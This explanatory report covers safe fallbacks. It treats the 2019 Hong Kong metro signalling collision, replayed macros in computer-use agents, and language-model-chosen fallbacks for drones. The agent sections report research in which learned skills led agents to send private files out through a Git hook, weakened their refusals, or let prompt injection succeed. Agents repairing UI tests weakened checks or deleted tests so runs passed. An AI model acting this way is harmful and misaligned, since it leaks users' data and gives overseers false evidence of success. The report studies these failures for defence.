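MTR had also received general warnings. The independent safety assessor it had hired wrote in February 2019 that it did not believe the system fully met international standards. It considered the likelihood of an unsafe incident unacceptably high, and repeated its concerns on 5 March. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills.

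MTR's panel defended that decision because the assessor's remit covered passenger service and the assessor had identified no specific reason to stop testing. Roderick Smith of Imperial College London, one of EMSD's experts, also found that nobody had clearly told MTR that further tests carried an unacceptable risk. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired, was more critical and found that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as authorisation for the drills.

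The assessor's warnings were a good reason to distrust a handover that nobody had tested with conflicting routes, even though they did not identify the bug. MTR could have kept trains away from the crossovers until Computer C had blocked a conflicting route in simulation. Staff could still have practised most of the recovery procedure.

The panel blamed three errors by the contractor: the incomplete documents, the failed rebuild and the missing block on the takeover. EMSD accepted the panel's explanation but added that MTR should not rely too heavily on its contractor. British authorities faced a similar issue after a 2017 incident, which the country's rail accident branch investigated in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (RAIB, 2019). A follow-up from the rail regulator, ORR (2020), covers how far a client should monitor a supplier's checks and review independent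 assessments itself.

### What MTR and its contractor changed

The panel recommended that the contractor replace the software team, correct the fault and hire an independent software assessor. It also recommended that MTR's own safety assessor cover trial runs as well as passenger service. Finally, it called for a better simulator in Hong Kong, because such simulations had previously required the contractor's overseas laboratory.

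The most direct change was to open the Tsuen Wan Line with only computers A and B and study Computer C later, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). This removed the dangerous handover but meant a longer stoppage if both computers failed. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reported that MTR also turned that year to a more standardised design that had run for a long time elsewhere.

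The new signalling entered service on 15 March 2026, almost exactly seven years after the collision. Some trains stopped slightly out of position on the first day, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026), and MTR's contingency plans included going back to the old signalling.

### Inherited errors and missing knowledge

The contractor had good reason to limit what Computer C copied. A backup that receives a corrupted record may crash for the same reason as the main computer. It might instead act on the record, which could be worse if the record marks an occupied crossover as empty.

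But withholding data gave Computer C only limited independence, because it ran the same software as A and B on the same kind of hardware. Wyman and Johnson, writing about nuclear reactors in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, warn that identical software in identical redundant systems can fail simultaneously. The problem also affects transport. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a British air traffic control failure in which a flight plan containing two different waypoints with the same name sent both the primary system and its backup into a fail-safe mode. Separate memories would not have helped if both systems then processed the same flight plan with the same program.

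A backup with different software offers more protection, and NASA (2022) lists it among the remedies for common-cause software failures. MTR's old signalling is such a backup, because its hardware and software differ from the new system's. But a second program needs its own development and testing, and staff get little practice with a system they rarely use.

The case for sharing data is that the main system holds data its backup may be unable to recover. Suppose a controller has closed a track because people are working on it. If the workers carry no equipment that the signalling can detect, a backup that relies only on sensors will reopen the track.

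Suppose, for illustration, that computers A and B both fail on 1,000 occasions, 100 of them because of corrupted data. If C copies all their data and crashes on those 100 occasions, the trains stop and passengers wait. If C rebuilds its data instead, it avoids those crashes, but suppose one rebuild in 1,000 omits a crossover. Rebuilding then replaces 100 stoppages with one handover that could cause a collision, which is a bad trade for a metro. If C is prevented from taking over with incomplete data, that handover becomes a stoppage, leaving one stoppage instead of 100.

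Independence was therefore a reasonable goal, but the rebuilt data needed checking. In Hong Kong, the rebuild failed because of a programming error, so a completeness check would probably have blocked the handover in an earlier test and exposed the bug months before the collision.

### Which data to copy and which to rebuild

A backup should copy from the active computer any restrictions that it can't detect for itself, such as closed tracks and temporary speed limits. It also needs a map of the crossovers and the paths that conflict there. Each computer should have its own verified copy, installed in advance, so that a fault in the active computer can't alter it.

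The backup should take fresh measurements of whatever changes quickly and can be measured, such as the trains' positions, the setting of the points and whether a crossover is occupied. This protects it from old or corrupted records, which is also why some fallbacks for drones and cars act on raw measurements when the main system's estimates are in doubt. But the measuring equipment must still be working, since C reads the same track sensors as A and B.

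Permissions already given to trains are harder to recover, because no trackside sensor can detect them. The Hong Kong design sensibly cancelled every route and stopped every train. Computer C then did not need a record of the old permissions, as long as it waited for the trains to stop before granting new ones. This works on a railway because trains can usually stand still safely, but a drone in flight would need another solution.

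For a crossover, it may be safest to both copy the record and rebuild it. Computer C would keep the two versions separate and treat the crossover as free only if both showed it as free. It would also check the copied record for errors before using it, so that a malformed entry could not crash the program. An outdated copy would sometimes keep an empty crossover closed until somebody checked, but that is much less dangerous than letting two trains onto it.

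### When the backup should refuse to take over

A standby controller can check its data before it lets any train move. If its verified map contains 12 conflict zones, it should require 12 complete records, all dated after the trains stopped. The expected count has to come from the map, because an empty table would pass a check that covers only the zones listed in the rebuilt table.

The software could still fail to use complete records, so the controller should also try to set two conflicting routes through each zone, without sending anything to the trains, and confirm that it rejects the second. A zone that fails either check should count as occupied.

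Refusing the whole handover could leave passengers in tunnels during rush hour, the kind of disruption MTR wanted Computer C to shorten. But the refusal can be limited to a single crossover while trains continue on the rest of the line. MTR ran a similar service under its old signalling for two days after the collision. The track at Central, the line's last station, was closed, but trains still ran between Tsuen Wan and Admiralty every three and a half minutes at peak times.

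## Recorded macros in agents that operate computers

Some software agents that operate phones and computers now store recorded macros and replay them. Unlike Computer C in Hong Kong, which took control with part of its data missing, a macro can be complete and still cause harm, because its actions fit the screen as it was when the macro was recorded. A wrong click can delete a project, leak a password or give away a customer's data.

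### Why agents store their actions

Without a macro, a typical agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, uses a language model to choose the next action, and performs one tap or keystroke. This lets it handle unfamiliar screens, but the model has to work out the same plan every time the agent repeats a task. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, studied agents that answered questions by writing database queries. In the three set-ups where they could measure it, planning made up more than 95% of the text the model generated, although the plan never changed.

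The results also varied between runs. When Weber and Taneja ran 42 tasks three times each, the answers disagreed on 38% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model. A stored script gave the same output in all 456 repeats. A company that has to explain its agent's work to an auditor has good reason to prefer the script.

### How AppAgentX replays a shortcut

*AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a smartphone agent that turns its own history into macros, called shortcuts. The agent records each screen it visits and each button or text box it uses. A language model then looks for repetitive sequences, such as tapping a search box, typing and tapping "Search". For each sequence, it writes a shortcut that lists the actions and describes when to use them.

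During a later task, the agent compares the buttons on the screen with the stored ones. If a matching button belongs to a shortcut, the language model uses the shortcut's description to check whether it suits the task. If it does, the model fills in details such as the search text, and the phone runs the whole sequence without further reasoning. The agent returns to single actions if the shortcut's conditions are not met or if the replay goes wrong, for example because the app responds unexpectedly.

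On a set of 50 tasks, shortcuts reduced the average number of steps from 9.1 to 5.7 and the time per step from 23 to 16 seconds. The model processed about 4,900 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, down from 9,300. The success rate barely changed, from 70.8% to 71.4%. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the agent did anything unsafe.

Recorded macros bypass the model's reasoning by design to save time. The model assesses the situation once, before the first action, and again only if an error occurs. A new hazard that doesn't interrupt the sequence causes no error, so it doesn't trigger another assessment.

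### How a macro brings back a hazard

Agents usually store successful runs, and they store only part of each. The system in *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) saves a template after a run with correct output. One filter discards the model's lengthy reasoning, and another removes names and numbers so the template fits other cases. If the reasoning included "this form shares nothing with outsiders, so I needn't ask the user", the template keeps the click without the condition that made it safe.

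A run can also succeed by unsafe means. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer records changes to a project. This hook sends the project's private settings files to another address, and the agent saves it as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the same file-sending hook.

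Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences of harmful and harmless tasks. Each sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session that carried over only the saved skills. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. These skills were written instructions that an agent reads and follows. An agent replaying recorded clicks would presumably have even fewer chances to notice that a skill was unsafe.

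Mao and colleagues also tried checking each skill for unsafe steps, both when the agent wrote it and when a later task retrieved it. In the new session, this cut one agent's harm rate from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, which kept a repaired skill only if it still worked on harmless tasks, the harm rate was 5.3% and the completion rate was 52.0%.

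Skills from harmless work can make an agent less cautious. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave such skills to five language models and then sent them harmful requests. The share of runs with an unsafe action rose by 10.3 percentage points on average. In one simulated household, an agent that had refused to microwave a mobile phone did so once it had general instructions for that kind of task. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar decline in caution, with no recovery over time. These findings are compatible with the 1.5% figure because Mao and colleagues measured harm on harmless requests.

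Zhang and colleagues also found that condensed skills led to more unsafe actions than the full records of the runs they came from. Condensing a run may therefore remove details that had restrained the agent.

Even a macro recorded during a safe run can become dangerous when the screen changes. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), pop-ups, cookie banners and late-loading content can make a click land on a different target from the one the agent checked. Macros can reduce this risk by waiting until the page stops changing, but language models often write macros that do not wait. *MacroBench* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested browser macros that four models wrote for imitations of popular websites. The macros worked in 91.7% of runs on simple tasks and in none of the eight runs on complex ones. No model's code met the paper's full standard, which required explicit waits and error handling.

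### A new consent box on an old form

Suppose a company's agent registers customers for training courses. On its first run, the language model reads the form, finds only a name field, an email field and a "Submit" button, and completes it. The agent stores five actions: click the name field, type the name, click the email field, type the address, click "Submit".

Some months later, the website adds a box above the button, already ticked, with the words "Share my details with partner companies". The company's rules require the agent to ask customers before sharing their data. The next registration goes as follows:

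1. The agent finds the stored fields and button on the screen, and the macro's description, "register a customer", still fits the task.
2. The macro types the name and address into the right fields.
3. It clicks "Submit" with the new box still ticked.
4. The website confirms the registration, and the agent records another success for the macro.

The customer's details have now gone to the partner companies. A model working step by step would have had the box in its screenshot and could have unticked it or asked the customer. In the first run, the model had found that nothing else on the form needed a decision, but the macro recorded only the model's actions.

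Locating the button more accurately would not have helped. EchoPath, a replay system for office software (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026, *EchoPath*), stores a picture of each button and finds it on the current screen before clicking. It cut median token use by more than 90% and median time by about 60%, even though Zhao and colleagues deliberately changed the screen resolution between recording and replay. It also rejects a replay if the button is ambiguous or a stored condition fails. But here the button looks the same, and a condition such as "the registration form is open" still holds.

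Now suppose the box starts unticked and the website rejects the form until someone ticks it. The macro fails, which is safer, and the agent falls back on a language model. If the model receives only the goal "submit the form", the easiest solution is to tick the box. The design in *Agentic Compilation* (2026) limits the model to finding the button or field that the script could not locate, and leaves the stored sequence unchanged. That controls costs, but finding the button again would not solve this problem, because a request for consent calls for a new step.

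### What SkillHarness attaches to a stored action

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLHARNESS*, designed a system that stores warnings together with actions. Its vocabulary is confusing, because a "macro skill" in SkillHarness is a general strategy written in words. The replayable template, which is closest to an ordinary macro, is called a "micro skill". Each macro skill is linked to micro skills and has three kinds of notes:

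- Success patterns pair a way of doing the task with a visible sign that it is finished, such as a confirmation page.
- Lessons from failure describe what to do when a known problem appears. If a form is rejected, for example, the agent should check for missing fields before it claims success.
- Risk guards are conditions that must hold before the agent uses a linked template. One might require the user's consent before the agent submits data.

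The agent builds this library by setting itself practice goals and attempting them. A language model then reviews each attempt. If someone has given the system a safety policy, SkillHarness turns rule violations that the planner detects during practice into risk guards. Otherwise, it discards them.

In use, the planner, also a language model, receives the current screen and up to three relevant macro skills. It chooses one small step and predicts how the screen should change. If the guards hold and a template fits, the system fills the template's blanks from the current screen and replays it. If a guard fails, the planner withholds the template and a language model works out the action instead. The model also works out the action when the template does not fit the screen. After repeated failures, the system stops trying that template. At the next step, the planner compares the new screen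 with its prediction.

The planner also passes any risks it has detected to the model that takes over, as constraints on that model's actions. In the consent example, the model would receive the goal and the warning "customer has not agreed to data sharing". It should then ask the customer instead of ticking the box.

Some guards may still not reach the planner. The instructions for creating a macro skill allow up to five guards, but the planner receives at most three per skill, so it would miss two from a skill with five. The system also retrieves some templates because they resemble the current situation, whether or not it has retrieved the strategy they belong to. Since the guards belong to the strategy, such a template could reach the planner without them.

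### What the SkillHarness tests found

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to learn the skills and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for most of the tests. They compared SkillHarness with an agent without skills and with two other learning systems: ASI, which learns from successful runs on training tasks, and SkillWeaver, which practises on tasks it sets itself.

Two sets of tests used websites. ST-WebAgentBench measures whether agents follow an organisation's rules while working in GitLab, a site for software projects, and SuiteCRM, a customer database. WASP measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. All figures below are percentages.

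| Learning from | Measure | No skills | Other system | SkillHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks (against ASI) | ST-WebAgentBench: tasks completed | 17.5 | 21.3 | 38.9 |
| | ST-WebAgentBench: completed within the rules | 14.2 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| | WASP: tasks completed | 56.4 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| | WASP: successful attacks | 20.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 |
| Self-set tasks (against SkillWeaver) | ST-WebAgentBench: tasks completed | 15.3 | 12.3 | 33.2 |
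| | ST-WebAgentBench: completed within the rules | 11.5 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| | WASP: tasks completed | 57.1 | 77.4 | 79.8 |
| | WASP: successful attacks | 16.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 |

Chen and colleagues report that SkillHarness reduced unsafe learned skills by 57.1%. Of the 46 skills it learned for ST-WebAgentBench, one broke the safety rules (2.2%), compared with 12 of ASI's 16 (75.0%) and 17 of SkillWeaver's 39 (43.6%). The 57.1 is the difference in percentage points between 2.2% and the average of the other two rates, which is a relative reduction of about 96%. It is unclear who judged the skills, because the main text describes a manual review and the appendix an analysis by a language model.

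The reported 19% gain in task success also appears to be in percentage points, since SkillHarness's four leads over the other systems in the table average 19.0 points. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 31.9% improvement in safety during use. The four safety differences average 26.3 points, but the 31.9% figure may include other tests.

On ST-WebAgentBench, much of SkillHarness's improvement came from finishing more tasks rather than from breaking fewer rules in the tasks it finished. After learning from training tasks, it broke a rule in about 20% of the tasks it completed, against 19% for the agent without skills and 18% for ASI. After practice on self-set tasks, the rates were 20% for SkillHarness and 33% for SkillWeaver. The WASP results are stronger evidence of safety, because successful attacks fell while completed tasks rose.

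Chen and colleagues also repeated the WASP test after removing SkillHarness's success patterns, lessons and guards. The rate of successful attacks rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, or from one to about nine of the 84 test cases. They removed all three together, so the result does not show how much the guards contributed on their own.

Another test, on OpenApps, altered the interface of simulated apps. Pop-ups and misleading labels reduced the completion rate less for SkillHarness's templates than for SkillWeaver's. But the rate covers only templates that the agent chose to run, and SkillHarness can withhold a template that looks unsuitable. Its templates can also be as short as a single click, and a shorter template has fewer steps that can fail.

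### Whether a language model is safer than a replay

Chen and colleagues argue that a language-model fallback is safer than a template in unfamiliar surroundings because it can interpret new warnings, whereas a template runs rigidly. This is plausible for the consent box, but their results do not establish it. When they removed all the templates, task success stayed at 79.8% and successful attacks at 1.2%. Only one attack had succeeded with the templates in place, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from removing them. The guards were also already blocking replays that looked risky, so the test did not compare the fallback with unguarded replay.

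Compared with using no skills, ASI's library more than tripled the rate of successful attacks, which fits the idea that a model is safer when it works step by step. But SkillWeaver's library lowered the rate, and attacks on the agent without skills still succeeded in 17% to 20% of cases. A model has to read the page to notice a warning, which also exposes it to hostile instructions. A fixed click sequence can't be misled by such instructions, though an attacker might still move a button.

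Chen and Wang (2026) show in *One Step, Four Clocks* that an agent can choose the right action and still fail because the screen changes while it deliberates. In a task with a moving balloon, correcting the position of a pending click raised success from 0% to 100%, even though the model responded no faster.

A model that takes over after a failure may aim for whatever the system counts as success. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that repaired broken user-interface tests. Some weakened a check or deleted a test so that the run would pass, much as a model might tick a consent box just to submit a form.

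### Guards that a language model has to judge

In SkillHarness, a language model detects risks during practice and writes each risk guard as a sentence. A language model also decides whether that sentence holds on the current screen. If the model overlooks a kind of hazard during practice, the skill gets no guard for it, and the planner may well overlook the same hazard later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike those seen during practice can still get through.

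Chen and colleagues also tested other models and found that the attack success rate varied widely with the model reading the guards. It stayed below 4% with the two larger Qwen models and GPT-5.4-mini, but reached 31.8% with the small model MAI-UI-8B, a result they attribute to weakness at following instructions. Another small model, OpenCUA-7B, had a rate of only 1.2%, but it completed just 21.4% of its tasks and may have been too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions either.

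Weber and Taneja measured how often a guard on a stored script let through a request that it should have sent back to the model. It did so for 2.6% of ordinary rewordings and 26% of requests near the limits of what the script covered. A check on the sequence of actions missed 11 of 13 such failures, because a script can call the right tool with the wrong values. Since the script always does the same thing, it repeats each of these errors exactly.

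Some guards do not need a language model. Ordinary software could compare the fields, boxes and buttons on the recorded form with those on the current one. In the consent example, the extra box would stop the replay whatever its wording. Harmless changes would stop it too, but the agent would then lose only the time a step-by-step run takes. Another option is a safety filter that examines every proposed tool call. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, such a filter cut the rate of unsafe actions by 24 to 46 percentage points.

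### When to retire a macro

Many systems decide whether to keep a stored procedure by counting its successes and failures. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong et al., 2026) shows why this method can take too long to detect a problem. If a change to a website raises a macro's failure rate from 5% to 25%, a counter that adds one for each success and subtracts one for each failure still rises by an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per use, so the agent's trust in the macro keeps growing.

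Zhou and colleagues give more weight to failures, according to how much each result says about whether the macro has gone out of date:

weight of one failure relative to one success = ln(0.25 / 0.05) / ln(0.95 / 0.75) ≈ 7

Suspicion of a macro can be tracked with a score that adds 7 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success, but never drops below zero. The score tends to fall by 0.6 per use while the macro is sound, and to rise by 1.0 per use after a change makes the macro outdated. A threshold that wrongly retires a sound macro about once in 160,000 uses retires an outdated one about 41 uses after the change. Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on question answering and programming, where software could check each answer, but not on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen.

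A macro that fails 25% of the time and is retired after forty-one uses will still have failed about ten times. That may be acceptable for looking up a price, but not for giving away customers' data. In the consent example, the score would never rise, because the website accepts every form and the agent counts each one as a success.

Irreversible actions therefore need a check before they happen. *DeltaReplay* (2026), which describes another replay system for phones, recommends that such systems confirm sensitive actions with the user. The registration macro could type the name and address, then stop and show the customer the form before clicking "Submit". This would still save most of the time, although people who have to confirm too many forms may stop reading them.

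## Language models that choose a fallback for drones and cars

When a macro for a web form fails, the form usually stays on the screen while a language model works out the next step, but a drone keeps moving. Suppose a delivery drone is descending towards a rooftop landing pad that has caught fire. Its position estimate is accurate, its motors work and nothing stands in its path, so the landing passes every check in its planner. A language model given the words "landing pad covered in burning debris" would probably recognise the danger, even if no engineer had anticipated a fire.

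The model might still be of little help. Its answer could take several seconds, and by then the drone would be over the flames. It could also propose something the drone can't do safely, such as landing in a car park that is out of reach or full of people.

Researchers at Stanford University developed three systems for these problems. Fallback-Safe MPC (2023), which contains no language model, always keeps a safe fallback available. AESOP (2024) uses a language model to choose among several prepared fallbacks, and FORTRESS (2025) uses language models to find new ones.

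### Model predictive control and recovery sets

Fallback-Safe MPC and AESOP both use model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller predicts how the machine would move over the next few seconds under different commands. It chooses the best sequence of commands that stays within the limits on position, speed and thrust, and sends only the first one to the motors. Then it takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. AESOP's simulated drone planned 4 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it executed about one in 40 of the commands it computed.

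Replanning at every step corrects for errors, but a plan that is safe for 4 seconds could still end with the drone flying fast towards a wall one metre away. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the plan to end in a recovery set, a set of states in which a known fallback policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. In the simplest example, the drone has landed on open ground with its motors off, and the fallback policy is to do nothing.

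In symbols, a set X_R is a recovery set under a policy π if

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every state x in X_R and every disturbance w in W

Here f gives the next state, g(x) is what the machine can still measure, and W is the range of disturbances, such as wind, that the designers allow for. The condition covers a single step, but it applies again after each step, so the machine never leaves the set.

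Whether a recovery set is safe depends on what its designers included in the model. A drone that lands on a busy road is motionless, so the designers have to exclude busy roads from the set. Hovering in an empty area also satisfies the condition if the model leaves out the battery, even though the drone will eventually run out of power.

### A fallback that works without the camera

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a system for machines that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. Such a network can fail badly in rain or darkness if its training images showed only clear mornings. A drone whose network fails may still be able to measure its speed and tilt but not its position. If its fallback is simply to land immediately, it could come down on a road.

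Fallback-Safe MPC prevents this by restricting normal flight. At every step, the controller computes two plans. The normal plan carries out the task using the full position estimate. The fallback plan leads to a recovery set and uses only the raw measurements that the designers expect to remain accurate. Both plans must begin with the same command, so each step towards the goal is also the first step of a path to safety. If a monitor then raises an alarm, the drone continues along the fallback plan computed just before the alarm.

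The fallback therefore keeps the planner's last trusted estimate of where the road is, without relying on new data from the faulty camera. Computer C in Hong Kong, by contrast, was partly independent of the main computers but lacked their data on the crossover. To allow for errors, the controller considers every position the drone could reach, assuming limits on the wind and on the error in its last good position estimate. All of these positions must be safe and lead to the recovery set.

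In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road two metres wide. It slowed before the road and crossed only when it had found a fallback plan that would land it on the far side. A comparison drone that computed its fallback after the camera failed came down on the road.

A larger test used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Sinha and colleagues trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to other weather and times of day. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs to calibrate the alarm and 900 to test it. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the test runs. More than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would have ended in failure without it.

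The probability that the machine stays within its limits is at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

where δ is the chosen tolerance for missed alarms, n is the number of vision failures in the calibration runs, and D measures how far conditions in use differ from those runs. With δ at 5%, 49 recorded failures and identical conditions, the guarantee is 93%. If D is 0.2, it drops to 73%. The designers can't calculate D without further assumptions, and it is likely to be largest in the unforeseen conditions where the guarantee matters most. Strict guarantees also require many recorded failures. A total risk of 10% needs at least 10 of them, and a risk of 0.1% needs at least 1,000.

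The alarm in Fallback-Safe MPC detects errors in the position estimate. It would not go off for the burning landing pad, because the drone's estimate of its own position is correct.

### How AESOP notices something unusual

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presented AESOP, a system for handling dangers that depend on what an object is and how it relates to the machine's task. A fast detector checks whether the scene is unusual. If so, a slower language model decides whether the scene is dangerous and what to do.

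The fast detector works on text. Object-recognition software describes the camera image in a few words, and an embedding model converts them into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Before the flight, engineers store the vectors for observations from uneventful flights. The simplest anomaly score for a new vector e is

s(e) = − max over stored vectors eᵢ of (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|)

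which is minus its similarity to the closest stored vector. If the best match has a similarity of 0.98, the score is −0.98. If the best match reaches only 0.70, the score is −0.70, which is higher and therefore more unusual.

Engineers set the alarm threshold by scoring each stored observation against the others and choosing a value that, for example, 95% of the scores do not exceed. About one in 20 ordinary observations would then raise a false alarm. The language model can dismiss these, but the machine may slow down each time while it waits.

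Describing and scoring an image takes about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer. In tests on written scenes for an air taxi, a small embedding model classified 93% correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. The embedding model had the advantage of comparing each scene with thousands of ordinary ones.

The detector's accuracy depends on the description it receives. On images from a driving simulator, the best embedding model classified about 94% correctly when Sinha and colleagues supplied an accurate list of the objects, but only 70% when the list came from the recognition software. They attribute the errors partly to the simulator's artificial graphics, so the drop might be smaller on a real road.

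When the detector raises an alarm, the language model receives the description and a numbered list, and returns one number. Zero means "carry on", and each other number stands for a prepared recovery set, such as "land in the grassy field". The planner already has a path to each of these sets. The model can't invent a manoeuvre, unlike the model in SkillHarness, which may work out a new action when a stored template fails a check.

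### Keeping the options open while the model answers

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that waits 2 seconds for an answer covers 20 metres before it reacts. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

so it needs 30 metres in total. A planner that ignores the delay would allow for only 10. If a fallen tree lies 25 metres ahead, the car starts to brake 5 metres before it and hits it at about 7 metres per second.

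Braking hard as soon as the alarm sounds would stop this car in 2 seconds and 10 metres, just as the language model's answer arrives. This is often best on an empty street. But a car that brakes on a railway crossing loses the seconds it needed to get clear, and each hard stop for a false alarm creates a risk for the traffic behind.

AESOP's planner searches for paths that keep every listed fallback available while the language model chooses. It computes one path for the normal task and one to each recovery set on the list. As in Fallback-Safe MPC, all of them begin with the same command. The recovery paths must also share all their commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer. After an alarm, the machine follows these shared commands until the answer arrives and then takes the chosen path.

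Suppose the car's two fallbacks are to stop before the tree or to turn into a side road 22 metres ahead, which it can enter at 5 metres per second or less. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared during the 2-second wait, it travels 16 metres and slows to 6 metres per second. It can then stop within another 3.6 metres, or slow to 5 metres per second within 1.1 metres and turn. If it had kept its speed during the wait, it could do neither.

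Sinha and colleagues prove that if such a plan exists at the start, the machine never breaks its limits and always has at least one fallback within reach. If the model answers in time and chooses a fallback, the machine reaches it by the end of the planning period that began with the alarm. But before an alarm, the planner may drop a recovery set from the list because keeping it within reach would be inconvenient, and that set could turn out to be the best one.

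### What the drones did in tests

In 500 simulated flights, a danger appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds after the start. The drone had four possible landing areas (two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park), and the language model could take up to 1.5 seconds to choose one. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen area every time. A controller that planned its recovery only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15% of flights, and a version of Fallback-Safe MPC that kept flying normally until the answer arrived succeeded in 23%.

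This is strong evidence that a planner has to allow for the delay. However, the test counted a flight as a success if the drone reached the area the model had chosen, even if the choice was poor. The 23% is also a poor measure of Fallback-Safe MPC as designed, because the original starts its fallback as soon as the alarm sounds.

The 1.5-second limit was too short when Sinha and colleagues queried models over the internet for their physical drone. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, timed 500 queries and set the limit at 4.3 seconds, which 95% of the answers met. They also kept the drone below 1 metre per second, so it could move at most 4.3 metres while it waited.

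The physical drone had to land on a red box. It diverted to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and went to hover in a holding area when both boxes were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor also raised an alarm, but the model judged it harmless and the drone landed on the red box as planned. The model's answers all arrived in time. These demonstrations show that the parts work together on real hardware, but there were too few of them to establish a failure rate. The drone also got its position from a motion-capture system in the laboratory, which would not be available on a delivery round.

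### How often the model chooses wrongly

AESOP can take a drone to the wrong place on time, or let it continue into danger. Sinha and colleagues tested several models on unusual air-taxi scenes, some dangerous and some harmless. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, failed to call for a fallback in 11% of the dangerous scenes and called for one in 10% of the harmless scenes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 18% and 28%. The models only had to decide whether to continue or fall back, so the test did not measure how often they would pick the right fallback.

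GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but much slower. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 189 metres during an average GPT-4 response and 31 metres during an average GPT-3.5 Turbo response. Both models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but more recent drone tests showed a similar trade-off. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the best-performing model took 5.7 seconds on average and 8.4 at most, while the fastest took 0.7.

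A rough calculation shows how the errors add up. For the physical drone, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm to catch at least 90% of the anomalies in a calibration set. Suppose that it catches 900 of 1,000 dangerous situations. If the language model recognises 82% of those, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the air-taxi test, 738 remain. If 95% of its answers are on time, the drone responds as intended in about 701. In 262 of the other cases, it carries on as if nothing were wrong, and in 37 the answer is late. (The figures come from different tests, and the calculation assumes that the model always picks a suitable fallback.)

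The most dangerous answer is a mistaken "carry on", because the drone then resumes the task that was about to harm it. The standard for accepting "carry on" should be higher than for an answer that triggers a fallback, as with the remote agent's "No" in Austin.

If the drone needed a second check before resuming its task, it would abandon more deliveries unnecessarily. That may be acceptable if alarms are rare, but not if one in 20 ordinary observations triggers an alarm.

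### Finding a landing place that nobody listed

AESOP's engineers have to define the recovery sets in advance, which is difficult if a drone flies over a city that changes from day to day. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, designed FORTRESS to find them during the flight. Engineers supply only a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the system works through three stages:

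1. While the drone is flying normally, a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, marks places in the camera image that match the description. Software converts these into coordinates and stores them. Each query takes 5.8 seconds, but the drone isn't waiting for the answer.
2. Another model lists general ways in which something could go wrong, such as "near human", "high temperature" or "worker injury". An embedding model converts each into a vector. This also happens before any alarm.
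3. When an alarm sounds, a planner looks for a path to one of the stored places that avoids both physical obstacles and anything close in meaning to a listed danger.

For a danger φ and a position x, the third stage computes

θ_φ(x) = Δ_φ − d(x, φ)

where d is the distance in meaning between the danger and a description of whatever is near x. This distance is one minus the similarity that AESOP uses. The threshold Δ_φ comes from descriptions of safe scenes, most of which must lie at least that far from the danger. The drone has to stay away from x if θ is positive.

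For example, suppose the threshold for "worker injury" is 0.30. If "ladder" lies at a distance of 0.42, θ is −0.12 and the drone may go near it. If "person on a ladder" lies at 0.25, θ is +0.05 and the drone must keep clear. These numbers are invented, but FORTRESS made this distinction on a four-legged robot in a room under construction. It accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder, although its safe data contained no similar accident.

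The planner then looks for the path whose worst point is least dangerous:

minimise over paths: the maximum of θ over all dangers and all points on the path

It accepts the path only if this maximum is zero or less. Unlike an average, a maximum does not let many harmless points offset one burning roof. If no path to a stored place qualifies, the planner tries the next place and then the next general strategy.

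### FORTRESS compared with AESOP and Safe-Lang

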